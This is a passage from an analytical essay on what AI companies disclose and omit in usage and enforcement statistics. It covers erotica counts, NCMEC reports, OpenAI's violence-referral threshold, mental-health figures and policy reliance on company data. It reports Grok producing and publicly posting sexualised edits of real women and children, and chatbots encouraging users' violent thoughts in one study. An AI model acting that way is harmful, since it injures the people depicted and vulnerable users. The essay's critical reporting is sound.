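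The confusion arose partly because NCMEC's form had only one box for AI, labelled "Generative AI". Companies ticked it for AI-generated images, for old images in training data and for written requests that produced no image. Amazon also added hardly any explanation. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, noted that the misreading lasted about six months and appeared in the press release for a Senate bill.

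By the end of 2025 Amazon had filed about 1.1 million such reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon's staff later reviewed them, confirmed 4,376 cases and concluded that the other 99.6% were false positives. Companies can therefore overreport a crime as well as underreport it, especially if the law punishes them for missing a case but not for sending a useless report.

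NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for the year. The table shows the breakdown that the Senate committee published, but leaves out Amazon's reports.

| What the report concerned | Approximate number, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without a written prompt | 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | 133,000 |
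| Trying to create abuse images from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
| Other uses, including chat | 3,000 |

These rows add up to about 330,000. Only about 2% concern people who made or had AI-generated abuse images, and in 40% nobody can tell what the AI did. The true number of people making such images could be much higher than 7,000, because people can run image generators on their own computers, where no company sees the results.

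A legal duty to report can also raise a count sharply. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023. A new law then required them to report it, and in 2025 they sent 105,877. NCMEC regards the higher figure as more realistic, which would mean platforms had previously left most apparent cases unreported. Some of the new reports are poor, though. NCMEC found quality problems in nearly 1.2 million reports from Meta about trafficking or adults approaching children online.

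### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. X's first official response blamed the users and announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). A source in a story that KEYT carried said staff had repeatedly raised concerns inside the company. Another source said that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok.

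Outsiders produced the first estimates of the scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. It scaled up from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in those 11 days, using an AI model to help classify the sample. The New York Times estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

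The first estimate amounts to 65% of all the images and the second to 41%. Chance can't explain that difference, because the sampling error with a sample of 20,000 would be only about a percentage point. The Times counted only women, and the two estimates were probably also based on different criteria for telling a sexualised picture from an ordinary swimsuit picture. The figure for children is less certain, because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth either way, and the age of a person in an altered picture is often hard to judge. Neither estimate shows how many of the people depicted had agreed to the edits.

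More than 99% of the three million images appeared to show adults, so xAI would not have had to report them to NCMEC. An image of an undressed colleague can do serious harm and break the law in many places, but xAI is not required to report how many such images Grok makes. Outsiders could estimate the numbers only because Grok posted its images publicly. If it had sent them privately, as ChatGPT does, outsiders would have had a few victims' accounts but no sample to base an estimate on.

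xAI first limited the image feature on X to paying users. In *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*, a news story, Robbie Torney of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media objected that xAI should have removed the feature. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, as Common Sense Media's *Statement on Investigation Into xAI Over Explicit AI-Generated Images* (2026) records, and X announced around the same time that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. xAI has since begun to include users' image prompts in its reports to NCMEC. The dispute continues in court: a survivor of child abuse has sued xAI, alleging that Grok turned real images of her abuse into new ones, according to OECD's *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026).

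### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged messages about violence. Staff had considered telling the police, but OpenAI decided that the account did not meet its threshold at the time, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting, and later found that the attacker had opened a second account.

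OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had since relaxed the threshold, so that a user no longer needs to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral. It said it would have referred the account under the new rules, and promised a direct contact for Canadian police.

This case would have been out of place in an enforcement report because it involved one person and no new technique, and before the shooting OpenAI had good privacy reasons not to write publicly about a customer it had banned. But OpenAI could have published how many accounts it banned for apparent plans of violence and how many of those it reported to the police. Its transparency page instead gives the number of requests it received from governments. In the first half of 2026, it received 620 requests for data other than the content of conversations, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency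 requests. The police began these inquiries, and the page has no figure for warnings that OpenAI gave them unprompted, apart from its reports to NCMEC.

Without such figures, outsiders can't judge from one shooting whether the old threshold was reasonable. OpenAI could easily have told the police about everyone it banned for similar messages in 2025 if there were only ten of them. If there were 100,000, nearly all of them harmless, reporting them all would have led officers to the homes of a great many innocent people.

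### Which crimes can outsiders see?

Outsiders know most about organised groups that spy, spread propaganda or steal on a large scale, because security teams investigate them and companies are willing to write about them. They know something about child sexual abuse because the law requires reports, although the totals depend partly on how hard each company looks. They learned about Grok's images of adults because the evidence was public.

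AI companies know very little about crimes that one person commits in private. Someone who uses a chatbot to threaten a former partner, blackmail a classmate or cheat an elderly relative will rarely appear in an enforcement report. In OpenAI's usage data, the same messages would probably count as writing or advice. Such offences may well outnumber cases of state espionage, but no published figure would show it.

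Companies publicise some crimes but underreport the total, in the sense that they publish no figure for it. Embarrassment isn't needed to explain the missing figure, because crime would be hard to measure even for a company with nothing to hide, and totals are also missing for abuses that cause little embarrassment, such as spam. Difficulty of measurement is a weaker excuse for omitting consensual erotica, because people writing it on a service that allows it have less reason to disguise it from the classifier.

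## Is the omission deliberate?

The lack of a sexual label in OpenAI's category scheme is deliberate in a weak sense. Somebody at the company chose the labels, and whoever wrote the classifier's instructions knew that people ask ChatGPT to be their girlfriend, because the instructions use that request as an example of role play. Gupta and colleagues go further and suspect that companies keep quiet about erotica because they have little to gain from being open. A company could do that by withholding a figure it has or by deliberately not collecting one. But the same gap would appear if its researchers were studying something else or protecting users' privacy, or if sexual use were too rare to track separately.

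### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

A company that published a figure for erotic use of its product might upset investors, regulators, business customers and Apple, which bans pornographic apps from its App Store. The best evidence that AI companies worry about such reactions comes from OpenAI's attempt to sell erotica.

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. Surprised by the strength of the reaction, he replied that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, postponed it to early 2026 and shelved it indefinitely in March. Some investors had asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026),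 which cites the Financial Times. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that Grok's sexual images had also alarmed investors. In September the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Reputation was only one of OpenAI's concerns about the adult chatbot. Models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Advisers warned that users could become unhealthily attached to the chatbot. OpenAI's software for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time, but some of those errors would have been adults mistaken for children, so the figure doesn't show how many children would have got in. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to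 release an adult chatbot* reports that OpenAI also wanted to drop "side quests" and concentrate on tools such as coding assistants.

The investors objected to selling erotica, which is different from counting it. Someone who dreads headlines about porn on ChatGPT might also dislike a published count, but if the true share is near 0.5% of conversations, as the comparison with WildChat's fiction suggested, the number might reassure them. A company about to sell erotica also has a reason to show that people want it, and O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, quoted a specialist who expected erotic content to bring OpenAI "quick money".

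OpenAI published the first Signals data in February 2026, while it still planned to launch the adult mode. It didn't add a sexual label, even though Altman's public promise of erotica should have made one easier to add. This suggests that embarrassment isn't the whole explanation. Inertia could explain the missing label, because Signals used much the same categories as the 2025 study, which came out before Altman's promise.

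OpenAI's incentives to disclose would certainly have changed if the adult mode had gone on sale, because a product's popularity is a selling point. Gupta and colleagues report that Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, has more than 20 million monthly users, and a company has no reason to hide a number like that. But a count of customers gives little information about what they do. OpenAI might have announced how many people had turned on the adult mode without saying how much erotica they or anyone else wrote. It could also have treated the adult mode as a separate product and left it out of Signals, as it does with Codex. Since the feature never launched, we can't compare OpenAI's disclosures before and after to see whether they increased.

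### Less embarrassing explanations

The main usage reports come from economists who want to know how AI affects work, and erotica has little to do with that. This explains the omission well in the early editions of Anthropic's Economic Index. It explains it less well in Signals, which OpenAI also offers to journalists and policymakers and which covers personal uses such as cooking. It explains it even less well in the June 2026 Economic Index, where Anthropic also studied personal uses, including what time of day people ask for recipes.

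Anthropic's researchers may simply have been busy. In December 2025, the team that studies Claude's effects on society had nine members in a company of more than 2,000 people, according to The Verge's profile, *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Most of them said they had more ideas than time. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, said that much of its work had dealt with measurable economic effects and that its research on people's emotional lives was fairly new. Still, a company chooses how many researchers to hire and in which fields, and hiring mostly economists would lead to mostly economic research.

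Privacy is a poor reason to withhold a total for sexual conversations, though it does justify handling them carefully. In the privacy rules it published in August 2026, Anthropic counts it as a harm if a reader can attach a sensitive fact to a small, recognisable group, such as one local religious congregation. The size at which a group becomes too small depends on the subject. Narrowing a group to 20 real people is much worse if they want advice on ending a relationship than if they like swimming. A single percentage for all erotica would not expose anyone in this way.

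Low figures for ChatGPT and Claude may also be accurate. ChatGPT restricts erotica and Claude's rules forbid it, so people who want it have reason to go elsewhere. The Next Web notes that smaller companies, which attract less scrutiny, already serve this market, and a futurist told Axios that she expects them to take more of it.

Concern for reputation may still be one reason for the restrictions. If so, it reduces the amount of erotica on the product without distorting the count. OpenAI had other reasons when it first banned erotic uses in 2021. Steven Adler, who led product safety there at the time, wrote in a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that the main concern was how intensely some users became attached to chatbots.

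Low rates should produce small numbers in the usage reports, but they are a poor reason to leave the numbers out. OpenAI showed in 2025 that low rates can be reported.

### Figures on suicide, psychosis and dependence

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many people show signs of serious mental distress when they use ChatGPT. The table gives these estimates, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The third column applies them to the 800 million weekly users cited by Zeff in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025).

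| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI defined each kind of distress, asked outside experts to review the definitions, and then looked for matching conversations in real traffic. It accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved. The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of distress. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

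The smallest figure in the table is one message in 10,000. Games and role play were 40 times as common, at 0.4% of messages. OpenAI is therefore able to estimate, and willing to publish, the frequency of something far rarer than erotica is likely to be. Erotica should also be easier to recognise than suicidal intent, which people often express indirectly.

These estimates are the strongest evidence against simple concealment, because they produced headlines that a secretive company would want to avoid. OpenAI also disclosed that its previous version of GPT-5 had behaved as intended in only 27% of a set of deliberately difficult conversations about mental health. A cautious lawyer might have advised against publishing any of this, since the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued OpenAI and Altman in August (Fortune, 2025). By the following March, the company faced at least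 eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths.

The timing allows a less generous reading. OpenAI released the figures two months after that first lawsuit, and 13 days after Altman had justified the return of erotica by saying that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's mental-health problems. By then, staying silent was already hurting the company. It also had good news to release with the figures, an estimate that its latest update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Adler called the release a small step and complained that OpenAI gave no earlier figures, so readers couldn't tell whether the number of people in distress was rising or falling. ChatGPT's answers could have improved as OpenAI reported even if more users were in distress than before.

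OpenAI similarly discussed child sexual abuse, one of the most stigmatized subjects, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026), while announcing a new detection tool and support for investigators. A company has no such progress to announce on consensual erotica, so publishing a figure would mean admitting to that use without any good news to accompany it.

This would also explain why OpenAI has a figure for emotional reliance but none for companionship. Its definition of reliance covers people who show signs of attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. Someone with a job, friends and a happy romance with ChatGPT would probably not count. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, but those tests measure how a model responds, not how many people have such romances.

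### Inconvenient truths at Anthropic

Ganguli told The Verge that his job is to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have incentives not to publicise, and to share them with the public as well as with Anthropic's leaders. The Verge found no direct counterpart to his team at OpenAI or Meta. His description has some support, because the team disclosed the pornographic stories and the spam network it had found with Clio, and admitted that Anthropic's safety classifiers had missed the spammers. Miles McCain, who built Clio, said he was surprised at how open the team could be about these failures.

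Anthropic's rules also suggest that the omission is not deliberate. The company treats unflattering findings as research results, and when it let outside researchers study Claude conversations in 2026, it gave up any right to veto a conclusion for making the company look bad.

But a rule against suppressing unwelcome findings doesn't require anybody to look for them. Anthropic has published only one share for sexual or romantic use, its figure for roleplay, and it was flatteringly low. Ganguli said the company's leaders had always supported his team. That could mean Anthropic tolerates bad news, or that the team hasn't yet found anything bad enough to test its tolerance. Anthropic must also approve the team's work, and its public relations staff stayed with The Verge's reporter throughout her visit to the office, so employees who had doubts might not have voiced them.

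### Outside researchers leave it out too

Researchers who don't work for the big AI companies often remove the same conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, a March 2026 paper by Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof of Stanford and Bigspin AI, leaves them out. Its finding that 79% of failures leave no obvious trace in what the user says therefore doesn't cover erotica. A chatbot can fail there too, for instance by ignoring a limit the user has set.

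*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, September 2026) analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, apparently using the release that leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. In the first WildChat release, a whole conversation was flagged if either OpenAI's moderation tool or a program called Detoxify flagged a single message in it. A long chat about a novel could therefore be left out because of one sex scene.

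Ma and colleagues then sorted what was left using OpenAI's own categories, partly to compare Australians with ChatGPT users worldwide. Any erotica that survived the toxicity filter would have been counted as fiction or role play. They found that self-expression was growing, but they couldn't tell from these categories whether sexual roleplay contributed to the growth. An omission can spread unintentionally when one company leaves out a label and outsiders adopt its categories to get comparable numbers.

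These researchers had no evident reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. They may have thought explicit material was irrelevant to their questions, unpleasant to read or risky to republish. Company researchers may well feel the same.

That doesn't rule out a commercial motive at OpenAI, since two groups can leave out the same thing for different reasons. But the comparison makes the gap itself poor evidence of bad intent. Expense is a weak excuse for either group, since Gupta and colleagues classified WildChat in several days for almost $1,000.

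### What would prove intent?

Proving concealment would require a record showing that a company had a figure for sexual use, or could easily have got one, and chose not to publish or collect it because of how it would look. A draft of OpenAI's category scheme with a sexual label crossed out would be useful evidence. OpenAI's researchers adapted the 24 labels in the 2025 study from a classifier that other teams in the company already used, so an earlier version must have existed. If it had a sexual label, it would still be necessary to find out why the researchers removed it, since they might only have wanted a shorter list.

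No record of this kind has become public. Several disclosures come near it, with different weaknesses.

Adler's essay shows that OpenAI's staff knew early on how common sexual use could be. In 2021 one of OpenAI's customers ran a text-based role-playing game on its models, and an analysis found that more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly sexual, including some that involved children. The figure comes from another company's fantasy game, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, so it can't be applied to ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether OpenAI did the analysis. But the episode makes it hard to believe that OpenAI never considered erotica worth counting.

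The internal document on life advice, which reached The New York Times in November 2026, is better evidence about ChatGPT. It shows that OpenAI had a broader count of personal conversations than the one it had published, but not that anyone decided to withhold the broader count. Companies produce many internal numbers that nobody thinks of publishing.

The closest thing to testimony about motive comes from Tom Cunningham, an economist who co-wrote the 2025 usage study. He left OpenAI that September, frustrated by limits on what his team could publish. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on sources who spoke to Wired. At least one other member of the team reportedly left. If the account is right, concern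 for OpenAI's image affected research decisions in the group that produced its best-known usage figures. But the complaint was about economics, particularly the harm AI might do, and the reports don't mention sexual use.

The dispute over the adult mode offers little evidence on whether the omission is deliberate. OpenAI fired a vice-president who had opposed the feature, but TechSpot reports that the company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. She objected to the feature itself, and her objection had nothing to do with usage statistics.

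Companies may be deliberately suppressing a known figure for erotica, but this evidence doesn't support that claim. It better fits a more ordinary explanation, in which economists designed a scheme to answer questions about work and everyday tasks, other people reused it, and nobody with the power to add a sexual label had much reason to do so. Concern for reputation probably also helps explain why a gap that is so easy to fix has lasted. An employee who wanted to count erotica would have to persuade managers to accept a risk for no obvious reward, and might not bother to ask. The omission could therefore continue without anyone ordering it, and there may be no document that records a decision.

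OpenAI's planned research could provide a better test of whether the omission is deliberate. When the company shelved the adult mode, it told the Financial Times that it would first do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments. It can hardly study explicit chats without identifying them, and it could then easily count them. If it publishes its findings on the effects but not how common the chats are, it can no longer say that sexual use was outside its research or too hard to measure.

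## How could missing uses mislead policy and safety work?

A missing figure can mislead a government whether or not a company left it out on purpose. The risk is greatest when officials treat a usage report as a picture of everything people do with AI. In February 2026 OpenAI offered decision makers its Signals figures as an alternative to the speculation and anecdotes it thought were flooding them. It wrote that growth in work-related use affects priorities in training and labour policy, and that uneven adoption across regions "shapes where public investment should go".

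In August, OpenAI began publishing figures for individual countries with *From asking to doing* (2026), again partly for policymakers. Images and other media were the fastest-growing use, making up 7.8% of messages worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Brazilian officials still have only anecdotes about how many of those images are sexual.

### Who cites the figures, and for what?

Governments cite company data, mostly on jobs and adoption. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cites an Anthropic study as evidence that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, automate work more often than chatbots do. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper on which countries lead in AI, uses Anthropic's Economic Index to show that Israel and Singapore use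 Claude most per head.

Company figures also reach governments indirectly. Both papers cite a 2025 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found falling employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI. The study used Anthropic's data to separate jobs where Claude mostly automates tasks from jobs where it mostly assists people.

In June 2026 Britain set up an AI Economics Institute. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to share insights with it, partly by building on data they already publish. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) acknowledges that any single platform gives only a partial picture. Pooling data from all four would help measure a use they could all count, such as coding, but their published data wouldn't show sexual use if none of them has a category for it.

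Safety reports can easily reuse figures that companies publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, reprints OpenAI's 2025 breakdown of ChatGPT use. It also cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 490,000 people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users. But the report had to rely on a survey of 404 regular users to describe why people use AI companions, and it lists limited access to real conversations as an obstacle to independent research.

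These documents use company figures to support claims about adoption, work and mental health. None uses a usage share to decide how much attention sexual use deserves, so they show how gaps in the figures could affect policy, but not that this has happened.

### A ranking that depends on one percentage

Suppose a regulator chooses which harm to tackle first by comparing the number of serious cases of each per 100 million conversations. Suppose also that one in every 1,000 sexual conversations causes serious harm, a rate invented for this example.

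In the AI Observatory's data, sexual content probably made up 2.4% of the conversations that a filter for work would keep and 9.3% of the whole pool. Suppose a regulator applied these shares to 100 million conversations and assumed that one in 1,000 sexual conversations was a serious case. It would estimate 2,400 serious cases from the lower share and 9,300 from the higher one. A different harm with 5,000 cases, perhaps some kind of fraud, would therefore rank above sexual content if the regulator used the lower share and below it if the regulator used the higher one.

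The result also depends on the invented rate, as the table shows.

| Sexual conversations that cause serious harm | Cases at a 2.4% share | Cases at a 9.3% share | Rank against a rival with 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 240 | 930 | Second either way |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,400 | 9,300 | Second or first |
| 1 in 100 | 24,000 | 93,000 | First either way |

Which share the regulator uses changes the ranking only if the harm rate is between about one in 1,860 and one in 480. A regulator with money for one study might therefore learn more by measuring how often sexual conversations do harm than how many there are.

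Neither share describes ChatGPT. WildChat's fiction suggests a rough estimate of 0.5% for the share of conversations that are sexual. At that share, one case per 1,000 sexual conversations would mean only 500 cases, and the other harm would still rank first.

The uncertainty about companionship is much wider than the fourfold gap in this example. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) advised Britain's AI Security Institute on companion products, but they could only put companion-like use at between 3.4% and 39.8% of general-purpose chatbot use. The low figure comes from an Anthropic study and the high one, which includes casual conversation and small talk, from an OpenAI study.

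That range also widened their other estimates. Companion-like use of general-purpose chatbots accounted for between 13.3% and 63% of the companion market's revenue. A regulator might concentrate on specialised apps if the share were 13.3%, but on ChatGPT and its rivals if it were 63%. Qian and colleagues recommended that the institute ask the companies for the share.

### Companion chatbots before and after the first deaths

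American legislators paid little attention to companion chatbots until people had died. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the first such lawsuit against OpenAI followed in August 2025. By the end of July 2026, state legislatures had introduced about 100 chatbot bills that year, and 16 states had passed laws, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026).

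JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, shifted its focus in the same way. Its 2025 chatbot report covered six policy areas, including privacy, security and workforce development. Its 2026 supplement is about companionship and minors.

Better usage data might have brought this attention earlier. JCOTS blames a lack of public information for delays in regulating social media, and sees the same imbalance in information between companies and governments with chatbots. But the shares that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 were small and would probably have reassured legislators. ChatGPT had also been public for less than two years when the first lawsuit came, which is a short time for any legislature to act. Missing data and neglect coincided, but the evidence doesn't show that one caused the other.

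Once the deaths became known, legislators acted without waiting for figures on how common each use was. JCOTS argues that documented harm to individuals can justify a law while the broader evidence is incomplete.

Missing data may have had more effect on which products the bills covered. Many target companion chatbots, which are sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. But in a British survey of teenagers that JCOTS cites, ChatGPT was the most popular companion. The AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. A law limited to such products would miss most of the use that worries its supporters.

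Virginia's two bills differed in which chatbots they covered. The House version covered chatbots that simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which might or might not include ChatGPT. The Senate version could cover general-purpose chatbots if the operator had at least 500,000 monthly users. JCOTS recommended regulating risky design features whatever the product is called, and it could support that recommendation with surveys, which partly made up for what the companies had left out.

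Legislators would not have learned much about children from a sexual or companionship label in Signals. Signals excludes users who say they are minors, though ten of the new state laws have specific provisions for minors. Minors who claim to be adults may still be in the sample, but nobody can identify them in the published figures.

### Labour policy and work-only samples

The Anthropic study that the UK government cited on automation was about software development, but the government described the finding as one about agents in general, in a paragraph that also covered cybersecurity and research. Programmers may well delegate more to agents than researchers do, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. The government based a broad claim in an official document on a narrow sample, but the claim had nothing to do with stigma, and there is no sign that any policy depended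 on it.

Leaving out sexual roleplay is usually reasonable in research on jobs. In January 2026 Anthropic used its data to estimate how much of each occupation Claude can perform, accounting for how often it succeeds and how important each task is. Data entry workers and database architects were among the most exposed. Adding erotic chats to the sample would not have improved those estimates.

A sample limited to work conversations can miss some of AI's effects on paid work. If someone talks to a chatbot about a divorce instead of paying a counsellor, the counsellor loses a client, but a filter for occupational tasks may discard the conversation because the user isn't doing a job. People who sell erotic chat or phone sex could also lose customers to chatbots. A study of what workers do with AI would not detect this competition, because the customers' conversations would look like leisure.

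This could matter in sectors where customers use AI instead of paying for a service, but nobody has shown that it has distorted labour policy. The British assessment also relied on job adverts, payroll records and estimates of which tasks AI could perform, which don't depend on a filter for chatbot conversations. The government concluded that the evidence did not yet answer many of the questions that matter most for policy, which makes it less likely to base a programme on one company's percentages.

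### Safety tests and staffing

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has looked into how companion apps handle sexual content and self-harm. For its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, it required four companies to describe their safety work between July and September 2025. Two of them, Nomi and Chub AI, had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, and neither had red-teamed all its models by having testers deliberately try to make them fail.

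eSafety also asked how many user reports the companies had confirmed as breaches of their rules. Character.AI had 3,164 about pornography and 642 about self-harm, and Chai had 504 and 28. Nomi had none about pornography and two about self-harm. Chub AI's rules mentioned neither, so a user could not report a breach.

Nomi's figure of zero is weak evidence that its product was safe, because a company without moderators is poorly placed to receive and confirm reports. Its neglect of moderation therefore probably caused the gap in the data. That gap can help to prolong the neglect, since a manager who sees no reports has little reason to hire a moderator.

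It is harder to judge whether the largest AI companies neglect these harms. OpenAI and Anthropic put a lot of effort into testing whether their models can help with hacking or biological weapons, but a fair comparison would need staff numbers and budgets for each kind of harm. eSafety's findings cover only small AI companion companies and do not provide that comparison.

OpenAI promised to test new models for emotional reliance when it released its estimates of how common reliance is. This fits the idea that measuring a harm draws attention to it, but the August 2025 lawsuit could explain both the promise and the estimates equally well.

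Usage data can also improve the tests themselves. JCOTS cites research suggesting that chatbots' safeguards can fail in very long conversations. If erotic and romantic chats run much longer than others, a tester who doesn't know this might write tests of two or three messages and miss the failures, even at a company that has assigned plenty of staff to the subject.

### Does severity matter more than frequency?

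Safety teams can answer much of this well, because they often rank harms by how bad they could be. Suppose misuse of a chatbot created a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that killed ten million people. That would be an expected 1,000 deaths a year, even if only a few dozen conversations among billions were involved. Learning that erotica was 5% of use instead of 0.5% would not change that estimate.

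The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, followed this reasoning. It tracked three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk had to be severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The number of people who used the model for something was not a criterion. The harm also had to be instantaneous or irremediable, so emotional dependence that builds up over months would be unlikely to qualify.

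This reply is convincing for biological weapons. It is also convincing for some sexual harms, since a company should look for child sexual abuse material even if it makes up one message in ten million. So missing usage shares probably don't distort priorities much for the most severe harms.

Usage shares matter more for harms that are common but less severe, such as compulsive use or unwanted sexual messages from a chatbot. Companies and regulators often rank these with a risk matrix, a chart of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. They can't estimate the likelihood without some idea of how many people are exposed. Work on severe risks also doesn't always compete with work on these harms for the same resources. A virologist who tests whether models give help with pathogens can't easily switch to studying romantic attachment, so a company may be able to work on both.

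### The cyberporn scare of 1995

Overstating sexual use can mislead policy too. In 1995 the *Georgetown Law Journal* published a study of online pornography by Marty Rimm, a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate. *Time* magazine, which had seen the study in advance, put "Cyberporn" on its cover. Its story reported that 83.5% of the pictures were pornographic in the newsgroups where people stored images on Usenet, a system of public discussion boards. The figure didn't cover other newsgroups.

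Rimm's largest dataset, more than 900,000 pictures, stories and film clips, came almost entirely from dial-up bulletin boards that sold pornography. People visited these boards because they wanted pornography, so the sample had a selection bias and could not show how common pornography was on the internet as a whole.

The 83.5% figure also had a very narrow denominator. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, marketing researchers at Vanderbilt University, pointed out that pornographic images made up only about 3% of Usenet messages, and that Usenet accounted for 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives about 0.3% of internet traffic. This estimate is rough, because one figure counts messages and the other counts traffic, but it is far below 83.5%.

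Senator Charles Grassley, promoting his own bill against online pornography, told the Senate that 83.5% of 900,000 images on the internet were pornographic. He had combined a percentage from Usenet with a count from bulletin boards. The number was already in the Congressional Record when *Time* reported the criticisms, three weeks after its cover story.

The Senate approved the Communications Decency Act, which restricted indecent material online, about two weeks before the cover appeared, so Rimm's figures can't have caused that first vote. They did contribute to the debate that continued until the Act became law in February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down the Act's main indecency provisions in 1997.

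A politician could easily make the same mistake with WildChat by announcing that one in ten ChatGPT conversations is pornographic, which would probably be about 20 times too high. Reuel told Guo that people are making highly consequential decisions about AI based on very limited data.

Studies of people who say a chatbot has harmed them need similar care. JCOTS describes one that analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 such people. When they expressed thoughts of violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. The study is useful for learning how conversations go wrong, but the researchers chose users who had reported harm. A legislator who quoted one-third as the rate for all chatbot users would probably overstate the true rate badly.

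Leaked figures have different weaknesses. OpenAI's internal count of requests for life advice covered its own users, so it avoids WildChat's main problem. But outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI defined life advice or drew the sample. Leaks can be selective too. An employee chose which document to give to the newspaper, and an employee who wants to expose a problem may pass on an alarming count and leave out a reassuring one.

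## How can outsiders measure what users hide?

Asking people is the cheapest way to find out how many use chatbots for erotica, but people seem to hide even much less embarrassing uses of AI, such as coursework and office work. Outsiders can instead disguise the question, record what people type or ask for their chat histories, though the people with the most to hide can avoid most of these methods too.

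### What people admit about themselves and others

Surveys of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points, according to Ling, Kale and Imas in *Underreporting of AI use* (2025). To see whether shame might be responsible, they asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it, but 90% thought the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report.

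Researchers ask about other people because someone who won't admit to something may still draw on their own experience when describing others. The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use* argues that the rates of AI use students report for themselves and for their peers should match, since every respondent belongs to the same population as their peers. That would be true if the students had estimated the percentage of peers who used AI, but not if they said whether the average student did. If 60% of students used AI, the average student would be a user, and all 338 respondents could correctly say so.

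Students may also overestimate their peers' use because they see ChatGPT open on so many laptops, just as they often overestimate how much their peers drink or have casual sex. Ling, Kale and Imas asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Many cited shame, and some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work. One thought that a small group of heavy users made AI use look universal. So shame is a plausible explanation, but the 30-point gap doesn't measure how many students lied.

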